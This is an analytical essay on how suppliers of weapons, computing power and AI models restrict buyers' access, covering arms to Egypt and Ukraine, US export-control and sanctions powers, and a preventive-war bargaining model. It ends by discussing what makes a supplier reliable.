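# How suppliers of arms, computing power and AI restrict access, and whether buyers can rely on them

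## What suppliers of strategic capabilities sell and how they can restrict it

Most states buy some of the weapons, computing power and artificial intelligence (AI) they rely on from foreign governments or companies. The supplier can withhold part of what it sells, attach conditions to its use, or later stop providing it. Any such limit is a restriction, and the state or organisation that depends on the supplier is the recipient. Restrictions matter most when the product is a strategic capability, meaning a weapon, service, stock of computing power or AI model that can change the outcome of a conflict or the balance of power between states.

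The United States limited the range of the artillery it gave Ukraine. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, it sent rocket launchers and missiles with a range of about 80 kilometres but withheld the Army Tactical Missile System, whose missiles can reach 300 kilometres. In *Why is the US sending 'downgraded' weaponry to Ukraine?* (2023), a report by the German public broadcaster DW, Stephen Blank of the Foreign Policy Research Institute said that Russia could mass equipment on its own side of the border without fear of a counterattack, and that Ukraine would gain greatly if this changed. Such a gain becomes a decisive advantage when it is so large that its holder can impose terms on a rival, and the rival cannot recover in time. In the same report, Gustav Gressel of the European Council on Foreign Relations saw a belief in Washington that it could steer the war to a "desired stalemate",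 in which neither army would have such an advantage, but he thought war was too chaotic for that.

### What the recipient buys

The United States also sent Ukraine M777 howitzers without the GPS navigation and onboard computers that normally go with them. The guns still fired, though guns without GPS are generally less accurate. A modern weapon depends on its hardware, munitions, spare parts, software, targeting data and trained crews, and a supplier can sell some of these while withholding others.

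Sometimes the recipient can replace what is missing. Ukraine's army fitted the howitzers with its own systems, including GIS Arta, software that coordinates artillery strikes. Media reports in May 2022 credited the combination with stopping a large Russian force at a river crossing. Other systems are harder to replace. Serhiy Hrabsky, a former Ukrainian officer, told DW that Western guidance systems are part of NATO's command structures and work only for NATO tasks.

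Ammunition can matter as much as the gun that fires it, so a supplier can sell the gun and keep the best round for itself. The CIA's *Soviet Tank Programs* (1984) compared several rounds for the same 125-millimetre tank gun and judged that a dense tungsten-alloy core probably gave one of them at least 20 per cent more penetration. The CIA's *The Falkland Islands and Lebanon Crises* (1982) predicted that the success of a few advanced weapons, including the French Exocet missile, would have a marked effect on the world's arsenals.

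A supplier can make a weaker version of an aircraft for export by giving it less capable electronics. The Soviet MiG-23 fighter had a radar and fire-control system that could direct missiles at targets beyond the pilot's sight. The MiG-23MS, built for export, had a less sophisticated radar in a smaller nose cone, according to the National Museum of the US Air Force's *Mikoyan-Gurevich MiG-23MS “Flogger-E”*.

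Suppliers also provide the specialists who train buyers' forces and service their weapons. The CIA's *Soviet and East European Military Transfers to Non-Communist LDCs* (less developed countries) found that buyers of more advanced weapons needed more Soviet help to train their crews and maintain the equipment. The number of military specialists that the Soviet Union and its East European allies had in the non-Communist Third World reached 20,000 in 1982, a record and double the figure of five years earlier. An army that cannot maintain its own air defences continues to depend on these specialists after it has paid for the missiles.

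Suppliers also provide AI as a bundle. Specialised chips in data centres provide compute, the processing power developers use to train and run their models. Training produces model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, and anyone with the weights and enough compute can run it. Most customers have neither, so they use hosted access, which means they send requests over a network to a machine that the supplier keeps.

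Few suppliers control these layers. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, estimate that the United States and China account for about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems, the most capable models of the day. They add that the cost of keeping up with the best developers multiplies by between 2 and 3.5 each year, so only a handful of states could avoid depending on others by building everything at home.

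A supplier's power to restrict access later depends on what it has handed over. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to release its full weights that month. Anyone with enough compute can run an open-weight model without the developer's help. The developer cannot recall released copies, but it or the Chinese government could withhold the next generation. A customer with hosted access is in a weaker position. Chavez (2026) points out in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* that American cloud providers hold the accounts, updates, encryption and infrastructure, which are most of the controls that foreign governments worry about.

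### Six forms of restriction

A supplier can restrict the same recipient in several ways, as the Soviet Union did with Egypt in the 1970s. Egypt asked for the MiG-23 in 1970. According to ACIG, a specialist site on air warfare, the Soviets quickly refused, and they had none to give because the aircraft was not yet in production. After more requests from Egypt and Iraq, they developed a downgraded export version in early 1973. The CIA's *Soviet Arms* (1985) records that Moscow continued major deliveries of other arms, which allowed Egypt to prepare for the October 1973 war with Israel. In 1975 Moscow cut shipments to make President Sadat reconsider his course.

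| Form | Example | When it acts | Can the supplier reverse it? | Can the recipient see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | By late 1984, the CIA reported, Moscow had exported no T-64 tanks, even to its Warsaw Pact allies. | Before delivery | Yes, by selling later | Yes, though perhaps not the reason |
| Limits on quantity or timing | A US rule of January 2025, Woodward and Rogoyski note, would have capped many countries' imports of computing power. | Before delivery, or between deliveries | Yes, but not the time lost | The shortfall, yes; the intent, not always |
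| Downgraded export version | The MiG-23MS had a weaker radar than Soviet models, according to the National Museum of the US Air Force. | Before delivery | Only by a refit or a new sale | In part: it can test its own copy, but seldom the supplier's |
| Use condition | Ukraine's defence minister told allies, DW reported, that Ukraine would pledge not to fire 150-kilometre missiles into Russia. | After delivery | Yes, with a word | Yes; it must know the rule to obey it |
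| Technical lock | The United States altered Ukraine's HIMARS rocket launchers so that they could not fire longer-range missiles, according to a newspaper report that DW cited. | The supplier fits it before delivery; it works afterwards | Usually, if the supplier chooses | Perhaps not until it tries the blocked function |
| Withdrawal of support | Moscow halted arms to Somalia in the mid-1970s, the CIA reported, in a dispute over the Ogaden region. | After delivery | Yes, unless the recipient has left | Yes, when supplies or service stop |

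The entries describe the usual case, but some restrictions span more than one entry. Buyers who expect a supplier to refuse them may also go elsewhere without asking. The CIA's 1985 survey covered 16 countries that had come to depend on Soviet-bloc arms. Several of them, including Congo and Seychelles, were open to Soviet offers partly because they thought the West was unfriendly and expected it to turn them down.

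Limits on quantity suit compute best, because buyers need chips in bulk. The January 2025 Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies received preferential access, countries under arms embargoes faced near-total restriction, and the rest were to have caps on the computing power they could import. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, before its main obligations took effect.

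A shortage is weak evidence of a restriction, however. At the end of 1984 all but three battalions of East Germany's roughly 2,300 medium tanks were T-55s, a 1950s design. But the CIA noted that the Soviets had for years been urging their allies to modernise their tank forces, and that the allies had responded with varying enthusiasm. Delivery times can also explain why a buyer gets older equipment. When Washington told Ukraine in 2023 that it would send older Abrams tanks, it said that this would shorten the wait.

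A weapon supplied under a use condition can still do what the condition forbids, so the supplier relies on the recipient's restraint and desire for another delivery. Conditions can be quite specific. Ukraine's pledge covered Russia itself but not the Ukrainian territory that Russia had occupied. With a technical lock, the supplier doesn't have to trust the recipient in this way. Gressel told DW that the United States could undo the lock on the launchers whenever it wished.

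Withdrawal of support becomes a cut-off when the recipient already depends on that support. How quickly a cut-off hurts varies with what is being supplied. An army with full depots can fight for some time after shipments end, but a customer with hosted access has no stockpile to draw on.

### Soviet export versions

The best-documented downgraded exports come from the Soviet Union. Its designers gave the MiG-23MS a simpler radar and the weapons system of an older fighter, the MiG-21MF. Syria was the first country to receive the aircraft, although Egypt had asked for it first. ACIG dates the arrival of two MiG-23MS and two two-seat aircraft, in crates, to 14 October 1973, during the war with Israel.

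An observer could tell this aircraft from the Soviet version by the smaller nose cone. The T-72 tank served with Soviet units, other Warsaw Pact armies and buyers in the Third World, but the domestic and exported versions looked identical from outside. In 1984 the CIA could not rule out that the domestic version was better. Its analysts did find one weakness in the exported tank. The liner that shields the crew from radiation seemed less effective than the one in Polish T-55s, and they thought Soviet units might have a better one. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) says instead that export models had no such liner. The two accounts contradict each other, though they may describe different production runs.

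Unlike the CIA, a buyer could cut into the tanks it had bought and measure the armour. But it still had no Soviet army tank to compare them with, so it could not tell how much the supplier had held back.

Suppliers had a practical reason for this, because exported weapons sometimes end up with their rivals. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, recounts that the CIA acquired Soviet anti-aircraft weapons in 1966 from Ghana, where a coup had just removed a government friendly to Moscow. It adds that the Soviets probably got a look at American F-14 fighters in Iran after the revolution there. A secret US Air Force squadron flew the MiG-23MS to train American crews. Gressel gave the same reason for modifying arms sent to Ukraine, saying Russia might capture a tank and take it apart.

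Western Europe had a similar practice, according to *they can buy it* (1994), an article in the US Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings*. European firms traded leading-edge systems within the alliance and with trusted states such as Australia, and sold scaled-down or outgoing technology to everyone else. They did so even though their home markets were too small to keep them competitive without exports. Competition still weakens this practice. The CIA observed that by 1985, competition from more sophisticated Western weapons had pushed Moscow to offer some of its most advanced systems to selected clients.

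### Legal powers

A government can refuse to sell from its own stocks, but it needs legal powers to restrict what private companies sell. The United States has three main sets of these powers.

The basic statute for weapons is the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. It requires a recipient government to agree to use American arms only for the purposes for which the United States supplied them, and not to pass them on to anyone else without American consent. Lawyers call the first an end-use rule and the second a retransfer rule. The permitted purposes listed in the Act include legitimate self-defence and internal security. The State Department applies comparable rules to companies' direct sales through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. These rules are use conditions in the sense of the table, and they are backed by statute.

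The Commerce Department controls exports of most other sensitive technology, including chips and AI, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations. It can bar the supply of American technology to a listed party, or base a ban on destination, end use or category of user, including nationality. It can also send a single company an is-informed letter, which tells the company that it now needs a licence for a named export. A licence gives limited assurance because, as Chavez notes, existing rules let the government revoke it wholly or in part without notice.

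These regulations were made for things that cross borders. The United States had not generally treated a foreigner's remote use of software located there as an export. Lawyers cited by Woodward and Rogoyski consider June 2026 the first time the government enforced export controls against access to a running AI model. That month, the government used an is-informed letter to require the developer Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing two of its models to any foreign person, and Anthropic disabled both models for all users.

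US sanctions law, mostly the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, lets the Treasury Department designate a person or an organisation, after which American firms may not do business with them. The United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, over the court's arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, and Khan reportedly lost his Microsoft-hosted email. Microsoft first told the British Parliament that the court had decided to disconnect him. It later corrected that testimony as inaccurate, after reports that the company had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose the service entirely.

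A sanctions order overrides any conflicting contract, so no promise from the company protects the customer against such an order. A company can also restrict a service without an order from its government, as SpaceX did when it limited Ukraine's use of its Starlink satellite network.

### The chokepoint effect

Every government has laws over its own companies, but few can use them to much effect abroad. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) attributes this difference to the shape of economic networks, which consist of nodes, such as banks or internet exchanges, and the ties between them. As a network grows, new nodes tend to attach themselves to those that already have many ties, partly because a messaging or payment service is more useful to each user the more users it has. Eventually a few hubs have very many ties, and most other nodes depend on them and find it hard to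 leave unless the others leave too.

Businesses build such hubs for efficiency. A state with jurisdiction over one can limit or penalise other parties' use of it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. This goes beyond a buyer's ordinary dependence on a seller. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, many of the penalties fell on foreign firms that may have had no presence in America. The penalties had force largely because those firms needed the global financial network, in which the United States is central. Britain had planned something similar before the First World War, when it intended to use its near monopoly over the communications infrastructure of international trade to disrupt its enemies' economies. Germany tried to develop wireless technology in response.

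Sometimes a supplier only has to threaten to cut off access. Chavez recounts that in February 2026 the Treasury Department proposed to bar American banks from holding accounts for the Swiss bank MBaer, which was already fighting a Swiss order that revoked its licence. The day after the proposal, MBaer dropped its appeal and went into liquidation. The Treasury never finalised the measure.

Control of a hub also lets a state read what passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few observers can watch everyone else. A state can have the power to read traffic or the power to cut others off without having both, because each needs its own domestic laws and institutions. SWIFT, a Belgian-based cooperative, carries payment instructions between some 11,000 financial institutions. The United States and its allies could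 obtain its data and cut banks off from it, so long as they agreed with one another. With the internet, the United States could require American companies to hand over information, but it had no domestic institutions for requiring them to cut another country off.

Woodward and Rogoyski apply the chokepoint idea to frontier AI, but they define the hub as a handful of products and the cloud infrastructure that serves them. By Farrell and Newman's test, AI in 2026 resembled SWIFT more than the internet, because export-control law gave Washington a means of cutting users off. Most of the arms trade fits the model less well. Somalia got into trouble in the 1970s because it depended on one seller, but it could look for another.

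A defence against the American power to cut off a service may do nothing against the power to read foreign customers' data, and vice versa. The power to read data rests on separate laws, chiefly the CLOUD Act, which can compel a provider to produce data it holds abroad, and Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which can compel a provider to help secretly with surveillance. Encryption is the main protection against such access. If only the customer holds the key, the provider can hand over only encrypted files, although a service that has to process the data generally needs it unencrypted. Encryption does not keep the service running once the provider has to shut it off. Chavez argues that European ownership of the provider helps less than it might seem to, because a European-owned service may still run on American chips, software, models and updates, and Washington can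 stop any of those.

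## The argument for denying a decisive advantage

A supplier may use these powers to protect secrets, raise a price or punish a customer. It may also claim a less selfish reason, which is that delivery would give the recipient a decisive advantage over a rival and that this would be dangerous. The argument has four premises:

1. The capability would give the recipient a decisive advantage.
2. That advantage would do harm. The losing side might escalate, the rival might attack before the capability arrives, the recipient might go on to conquer its rival, or the supplier might lose its influence over the recipient.
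3. A restriction would prevent the advantage.
4. The restriction would cost less than the harm it avoids.

The argument needs all of them. A supplier can correctly judge a missile's power and still have no good reason to withhold it, for instance if the recipient can buy a similar one elsewhere.

### Objections and replies

Single weapons seldom decide wars, and the other side can disperse its forces once it knows a missile's range. A defender of restrictions can answer that a weapon is dangerous if it improves the recipient's odds of victory enough for the rival to prefer fighting at once. In the worked example below, an improvement of seven percentage points is enough. But a supplier who gives this answer is relying on a shift in the odds, which is a much lower standard than a decisive advantage in the ordinary sense.

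Even a large advantage may do good if the right side has it. A country resisting an invasion could end the war sooner and deter the next one. Weapons can also remove a reason to fight. A state that expects its protector to abandon it may start a war while it still has help, but it has less need to if it is well armed. Supporters of denial reply that the rival decides whether to escalate, and will look at what the recipient could do with the capability, however just the recipient's cause. They add that a recipient's aims may grow with its strength. Neither reply addresses the supplier's loss of influence, which harms the supplier but may benefit everyone else.

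A restriction may only delay a determined recipient, who will look for substitutes. Delay can still matter, because a slow change in the balance of power is less likely to provoke an attack than a fast one. Benson and Smith (2021), in *Commitment Problems in Alliance Formation*, ask why new alliances rarely provoke preventive wars even though they can shift power a great deal. In their theory, prospective allies offer their common enemy concessions to make up for its expected losses, and such bargains are possible only if something limits the alliance's power or how quickly it takes effect.

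The hardest objection to answer is that the recipient suffers most of the harm from a restriction, in lives and territory, while the supplier decides whether that harm is acceptable. The benefit is also impossible to measure, because it is a disaster that didn't happen. Suppliers reply that even a small cut in the chance of nuclear war is worth a great deal, and that they can lift a restriction later but can't easily take missiles back. But a later delivery doesn't bring back the people and towns lost in the meantime, which weakens the second point.

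### Why a rival might attack before delivery

War is destructive, so there is usually some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* gives two main reasons why rational states might fail to reach one. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit themselves to keeping the bargain. Preventive war results from the second problem. A state that is about to grow stronger can promise not to exploit its new strength, but no court or police force can hold it to that promise.

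His model fits an arms delivery well. Suppose a recipient expects a weapon in the next period, say next year, and its rival knows this. The recipient's chance of winning a war is p now and p′ after delivery. The assumptions are as follows:

- The two sides divide a stake worth 1 in each period, and a payoff one period later is worth δ times as much as the same payoff now, where δ is between 0 and 1.
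- The winner of a war keeps the whole stake from then on, and the war costs the rival c, once.
- In peacetime the recipient proposes the division each period, and the rival accepts it or fights.
- Both sides know all these numbers, neither likes nor dislikes risk for its own sake, and nobody can enforce a promise about later periods.

The analysis starts after the delivery and works backwards. A stake of 1 in every period has a total value of 1/(1−δ), so a rival that fights after the delivery can expect (1−p′)/(1−δ) − c. The recipient sets the terms by then, and it offers the rival exactly this much.

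Before the delivery, the recipient can try to buy peace. The most it can give away is the whole stake for one period, which is worth 1. The rival's best possible return from waiting is therefore

1 + δ[(1−p′)/(1−δ) − c].

If it attacks at once, while the recipient is still weak, it can expect

(1−p)/(1−δ) − c.

The rival attacks if the second amount is larger than the first. Multiplying both by (1−δ) and collecting terms gives Fearon's condition:

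δp′ − p > c(1−δ)².

When δ = 0.9, p = 0.5 and c = 1, the right side is 0.01. If the weapon raises the recipient's chance of winning to 0.8, the left side is 0.72 − 0.5 = 0.22, so the rival attacks. Attacking is worth 4 to the rival, and waiting is worth at most 1.9. If the weapon raises the chance only to 0.55, the left side is −0.005 and the rival does not attack, because waiting is now worth up to 4.15. To keep the peace, the recipient has to give up at least 85 per cent of the stake in the first period. The rival attacks if the weapon raises the recipient's chance above about 0.567.

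Fearon stresses that the rival, whose relative power is declining, fears the peace it will have to accept once the recipient has grown stronger, rather than an invasion. In this model, war can break out even when neither side misjudges the other's strength or intentions and both can see that they would be better off without it, because the recipient can't make a believable promise.

If war is costly enough, the rival will not attack. The condition as written does not show this, because it holds only while fighting after the delivery would still be worth something to the rival, which in the example with p′ = 0.8 means that c is no more than 2. Above that, the recipient can take the whole stake after delivery, so the rival compares 5 − c from attacking with 1 from waiting, and attacks only if c is below 4. The entire future stake is worth 10, so a war that costs the rival two-fifths of it is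 enough to prevent the attack. A war between nuclear powers would presumably cost more than that.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) reaches a similar result but assumes that fighting permanently destroys a fraction d of the stake. If the two sides care almost as much about the future as the present, the declining side attacks when the rise in its opponent's chance of winning, multiplied by (1 − d), is greater than d. A rise of 30 percentage points then leads to war only if fighting would destroy less than about 23 per cent of the stake. In Fearon's version, war causes a one-time loss, which is small compared with the value of an endless future. Anyone who uses the model to justify a restriction should therefore say whether the damage would be temporary or permanent, because patient states might fight if it is temporary but settle if it is permanent.

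Powell's general finding is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides together would save by not fighting, so the speed of the shift matters as well as its size. In the numerical example, a single delivery that takes the recipient from 0.5 to 0.8 causes a war. Four smaller deliveries, one per period, could take it to 0.56, 0.63, 0.71 and 0.79 without causing a war. The recipient would have to leave the rival more than nine-tenths of the stake in each of those four periods, but it would end up almost as strong as after the single delivery.

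Fearon also points out that a rising state may gain by limiting its own strength, since this may avert an attack. A supplier can set that limit for the recipient by restricting access. The restriction works as long as the rival believes the supplier will keep it in place, so the supplier faces a commitment problem too.

It is uncertain how often rivals reason like this. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian military power, and Fearon thinks this fear made them much more willing to risk a war. But they also seem to have hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would give way, so he doesn't think the preventive motive caused the war by itself.

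### Secret deliveries and rivals with their own suppliers

If the supplier can deliver in complete secrecy, that seems to solve the recipient's problem, because the rival cannot attack before the weapon arrives. By the time the rival learns of the weapon, the recipient's chance of winning is already 0.8, and the rival does better to accept the new terms than to fight.

Secrecy stops working once the rival suspects something. If the rival thinks a delivery is on its way with probability q, and can't check before the weapon arrives, it has to replace p′ with an expected future chance of p + q(p′ − p). With the same numbers, the rival attacks if q is above about 22 per cent, even if the recipient offers it the whole stake for a period. It may therefore attack when there is an almost four-in-five chance that no delivery is coming. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) finds the same pattern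 for states that build up their own arms. When everyone can see the investment, the threat of a preventive war deters it and peace prevails. When the investment is hidden, a state may be tempted to present its new strength as an accomplished fact, and adversaries who know this may strike without conclusive evidence.

A rival that doesn't know a supplier has turned down a recipient's request may therefore still launch a preventive attack on the recipient. Restricting supply prevents such an attack only when the rival can see the restriction and believes it.

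A rival with its own supplier may not need to attack. If it receives a matching weapon at the same time, the recipient's chance of winning stays at 0.5 and the reason for war disappears. But if the rival's weapon comes one period late, the recipient has an advantage for that period and may use it. If war also lowers the recipient's payoff by 1, attacking in that period is worth 7 to it, while taking the whole stake for the period without fighting and then returning to the old balance is worth 6.4. The rival can foresee this and attacks first, as it would have without a supplier. Two suppliers who each promise to keep the balance can therefore still cause a war if one is slower.

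### Soviet arms for Egypt, 1970–73

After Israel defeated Egypt in 1967 and occupied the Sinai peninsula, the Soviet Union rebuilt Egypt's forces. It replaced almost 80 per cent of the lost aircraft, tanks and artillery within six months, according to *The Russians Are Going* (Daigle, 2004). When Israeli aircraft raided deep into Egypt in 1970, Moscow also sent air defence units. It was much less willing to supply weapons that could reach Israel. In *Soviet-American Co-Operation. Consequences For West Asia*, the Indian columnist Girilal Jain listed Tu-16 bombers, MiG-23s and surface-to-surface missiles among the arms Moscow had repeatedly refused, although the MiG-23 was not yet available when Egypt first asked for it (see the previous section).

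William Rogers, the American secretary of state, thought this was deliberate. He told President Nixon in 1971, in a conversation Daigle quotes from the White House tapes, that Egypt had the strongest air defence missile sites outside the Soviet Union. Moscow was giving Egypt the means to feel secure, he said, but wanted to "keep it right where it is", because the dispute turned the Arab world against the United States. On this view, Moscow did want to prevent a decisive advantage, for the sake of its own influence.

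Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, told Soviet leaders in March 1971 that they had put him two steps behind Israel and that he wanted only equality, according to General Gamasy's memoirs, quoted in yom-kippur-1973.info's *Al-Sadat ends the services of all Soviet military experts*. On 17 July 1972 he ended the mission of the Soviet military advisers. The CIA's *Weekly Summary* (1972) reported that he had alluded to a disagreement over the supply and control of weapons, and would not accept restrictions on Egypt's freedom to make its own political decisions. A week later, according to the CIA's *Egypt-USSR* (1972), he blamed Moscow for failing to honour its commitments.

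At first the restriction seemed to have kept the peace. In August 1972 the CIA's *The Russian Ouster* judged that a major Egyptian attack had become even less likely. Its analysts thought Egypt could not hold ground across the Suez Canal for more than a day or so. On 6 October 1973 Egyptian troops crossed the canal, and they still held ground on the far side when the fighting stopped.

Egypt went to war largely without the weapons that Moscow had refused. According to a report in the Israel State Archives, from a source inside Egypt just before the war, Egypt's new medium-range missiles were not yet operational and would not be used in the attack. Twelve Egyptian pilots were learning to fly the MiG-23 in the Soviet Union and would not be back in time. A supplier who believed that withholding these weapons would prevent a war was therefore mistaken.

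A more favourable reading is that the limits affected what kind of war Egypt could fight. Its army advanced a short way into Sinai under the protection of Soviet air defence missiles, and it had few means of striking Israeli cities. *History News Network* notes that the Soviets did supply Scud missiles and even helped to fire them during the war, and Israel's reaction suggests that limiting such weapons could reduce the risk of escalation. *Multipolar Nuclear Dynamics in the Middle East* (2008) recounts that Israel misread American intelligence about the Scuds and overestimated the threat from Soviet nuclear warheads that it believed had come with them. It links such misperceptions to Israel's first full-scale nuclear alert.

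The case is a poor test of whether the refusals delayed the war, because it isn't clear that Sadat wanted one earlier. CIA analysts strongly doubted that the refusals were his real reason for sending the Soviets home. They thought he had used the lack of "offensive" weapons as an excuse not to attack, which he didn't want to do anyway. Daigle's evidence also counts against the refusals as the reason, since Sadat told Rogers in May 1971 that all Soviet ground troops would leave within six months if Egypt and Israel could reach an interim settlement. Some writers doubt that there was a serious refusal at all. History News Network (2017) calls the expulsion a deception, and an earlier article there argues that any refusal of offensive weapons was too short-lived to explain a major crisis.

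Moscow's loss is easier to see. At the peak it had more than 15,000 military personnel in Egypt, including air and naval units that served Soviet purposes, and most of them left in 1972. Jain thought that Moscow could not have given in to Sadat without practically letting him control its policy in the region. That may be right, but the case shows that a supplier can lose influence by withholding a weapon as well as by delivering one.

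### Longer-range weapons for Ukraine, 2022–24

Ukraine's allies also held back the weapons with the longest reach, but they released most of them in the end.

| Date | Step | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | The first American HIMARS launchers arrive, with guided rockets | 80 km |
| May 2023 | Britain says it is supplying Storm Shadow cruise missiles | More than 250 km |
| October 2023 | Ukraine first fires ATACMS missiles, in a shorter-range cluster version | 165 km |
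| April 2024 | Ukraine has the longer-range ATACMS and uses it in occupied Crimea | 300 km |
| May 2024 | Washington allows strikes just inside Russia to defend the Kharkiv region, but not with ATACMS | 80 km |
| November 2024 | Washington allows Ukraine to fire ATACMS into Russia | 300 km |

Washington's stated worry was escalation. In September 2022 the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, said that supplying long-range missiles would cross a "red line" and make the United States a party to the conflict. According to DW, an American official told the *Wall Street Journal* that the changes to the HIMARS launchers were meant to reduce the risk of escalation. Stephen Blank thought the fear was exaggerated, but he said some European allies were more worried than Washington, and that President Biden took their concerns into account to keep NATO united.

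The preventive-war model needs adapting here because Russia had already attacked. Russia had to choose whether to escalate before each new weapon took effect, perhaps by striking supply routes in NATO countries or by using a nuclear weapon. A war with NATO would have done Russia far more harm than the war it was fighting, and in the model, the prospect of enough harm prevents an attack. Delivering weapons in smaller, slower steps also makes an attack less likely. For both reasons, the model supports a gradual release of 300-kilometre missiles more than a permanent ban.

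Russia did respond when the last limit was lifted. On 19 November 2024 Ukraine fired ATACMS into the Bryansk region, and on the same day President Putin approved a revised nuclear doctrine that widened the stated conditions for nuclear use. Two days later Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, without a nuclear warhead, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, but it didn't attack a NATO country.

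Supporters of the staged approach can argue that it worked, because Ukraine received the missiles, Russia had time to get used to each step, and the war stayed inside Ukraine and nearby Russian regions. Critics can argue that Russia's threats were never serious, so two years of caution achieved nothing. Gustav Gressel told DW in 2023 that any restraint in Western deliveries signalled to Putin that the West was not serious and that he could win by waiting. The delay also gave Russian forces time to move aircraft and depots out of range, so the same missiles were probably less useful in 2024 than they would have been in 2022.

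Both accounts predict the actual outcome, that Russia and NATO did not go to war. Choosing between them requires knowing what Russian leaders would have done if the missiles had arrived all at once in the summer of 2022. The events of November 2024 count against the strongest version of the escalation argument, in which 300-kilometre strikes on Russia lead to a war with NATO. They are weaker evidence about 2022, when Russia had not yet experienced two years of smaller steps.

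### Israel's qualitative military edge

The United States doesn't apply the argument to Israel, whose military advantage it is legally required to preserve. Congress wrote Israel's "qualitative military edge" into law in 2008 and defined it as the ability to defeat any credible conventional threat from a state, a coalition of states or a non-state group while suffering minimal damage and casualties. The definition says Israel should do this with superior weapons and other military means, in sufficient quantity. When the government notifies Congress of certain major arms sales to another country in the region, it must include a determination that the sale will not adversely affect that edge.

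The policy is older than the statute. According to Daigle, Nixon affirmed at a meeting in February 1971 that the United States would maintain the military balance in Israel's favour for the time being. During the 1973 war he sent Israel arms by air.

This is hard to reconcile with a general rule against decisive advantages, but it fits the preventive-war model fairly well. In that model, a rival attacks because the balance is about to change, however uneven it already is. If everyone expects an advantage to last, the weaker side has no reason to attack this year rather than next. But a large sale of advanced aircraft to one of Israel's neighbours could cause the kind of sudden shift that leads to war. Defenders of Israel's edge can therefore use the same model as the people who wanted to limit Ukraine's missiles.

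They still have to address the other harms the argument raises. A state that feels secure may see no reason to compromise, and the supplier may lose its influence over it. In 1972 the CIA thought that most Israelis believed they had become secure by refusing to take risks for a settlement. Their confidence rested partly on American assurances that weapons would keep coming, and analysts expected them to ask why they should upset such a favourable situation. In 1971 Nixon had asked why the United States provided the arms if Israel refused to negotiate. At the end of June that year he suspended aircraft deliveries to Israel, partly, Daigle argues, to help get the Soviets out of Egypt. A lasting advantage also doesn't always deter an attack. In October 1973 Egypt attacked an opponent it expected to remain stronger, hoping to change a peace it could not accept.

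### A lead in frontier AI

Supporters of export controls have made a similar case about AI. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that well-enforced limits on chip exports to China might leave the United States and its allies as the only states with the most powerful models. He wrote that their temporary lead might become a durable advantage because AI systems can help build better ones. He wanted to deny China such an advantage and perhaps secure one for the United States and its allies, so his position is closer to the policy of preserving Israel's military edge than to a policy of balance.

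Such a lead could provoke the reaction that Fearon describes. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies his two explanations to the period before one state develops artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and claims that commitment problems in particular contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states would respond to a bid for AI dominance with sabotage, from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. A state risks less by sabotage than by war, and sabotage only has to stop the balance from shifting. Outsiders also find it hard to see how far a developer has got, so a rival might act on suspicion, as in the model of secret deliveries. *Superintelligence Strategy* also proposed restrictions on chips and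 model weights, mainly to keep dangerous capabilities from rogue actors such as terrorists.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubted that a lead in models would bring so much power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), they argued that people and institutions take a long time to change how they work, so the effects of AI would spread over decades. Models have improved quickly since then, but this doesn't settle the matter, because their claim is about how fast an army or an economy can use a better model. They opposed nonproliferation as a general policy because they thought it hard to enforce and feared that keeping AI in a few hands would create single points of failure. By that reasoning, allies should have broad access. It is also uncertain how long any lead would last, since a follower such as Moonshot can release its weights to everyone.

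The American government's treatment of its allies in 2026 doesn't follow easily from either side of this debate. In Axios' July 2026 report *Trump puts allies on notice*, President Trump said the United States was "leading everybody by a lot". The report describes an administration that was blocking allies from the most powerful models and judging partners by how they could help America win the AI race. By then, Washington had lifted the controls it imposed on two Anthropic models in June, but the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access.

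Denying a decisive advantage is a weak justification for these limits, because hosted access that the supplier can end would hardly let Belgium or the United Arab Emirates impose terms on anyone. A supplier might have other reasons, such as fearing that a model's cyber capabilities would reach an enemy through an ally, or wanting to stay ahead of everyone, including its allies.

The allies quoted by Axios asked for a say in the decisions as well as access to the models. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, wanted trusted partners to help set common standards for control, so that nobody imposed them from outside. The European Commission was seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model and meanwhile had a cyber model from OpenAI. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, said governments were concluding that they should work with the American suppliers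 where they could and "build around what we can't".

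## What makes a supplier reliable, and how buyers respond to cut-offs

A supplier is reliable to the extent that its conduct over time matches what it led the recipient to expect, including any restrictions the recipient knew about. A firm that openly sells an older radar and supplies parts for it for thirty years is reliable, while a government that provides its best missiles and then stops servicing them without warning is not, even though the original offer was generous.

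Goodwill doesn't guarantee reliability either. A friendly president may lose a vote in the legislature, as Gerald Ford did over arms for Turkey. A supplier that dislikes its customer may keep delivering because it needs the money. A supplier may also be unable to cut buyers off. Once Moonshot has released a model's weights, for example, it can't cut off anyone who has a copy.

A recipient forms its expectations from contracts, statutes, officials' assurances and past practice. When these conflict, the supplier may follow the letter of a law but break what everyone thought had been agreed. Surprises can also favour the recipient. Ukraine benefited when Washington sent the long-range missiles it had withheld, but the reversal gave other recipients a reason to treat an American refusal as temporary.

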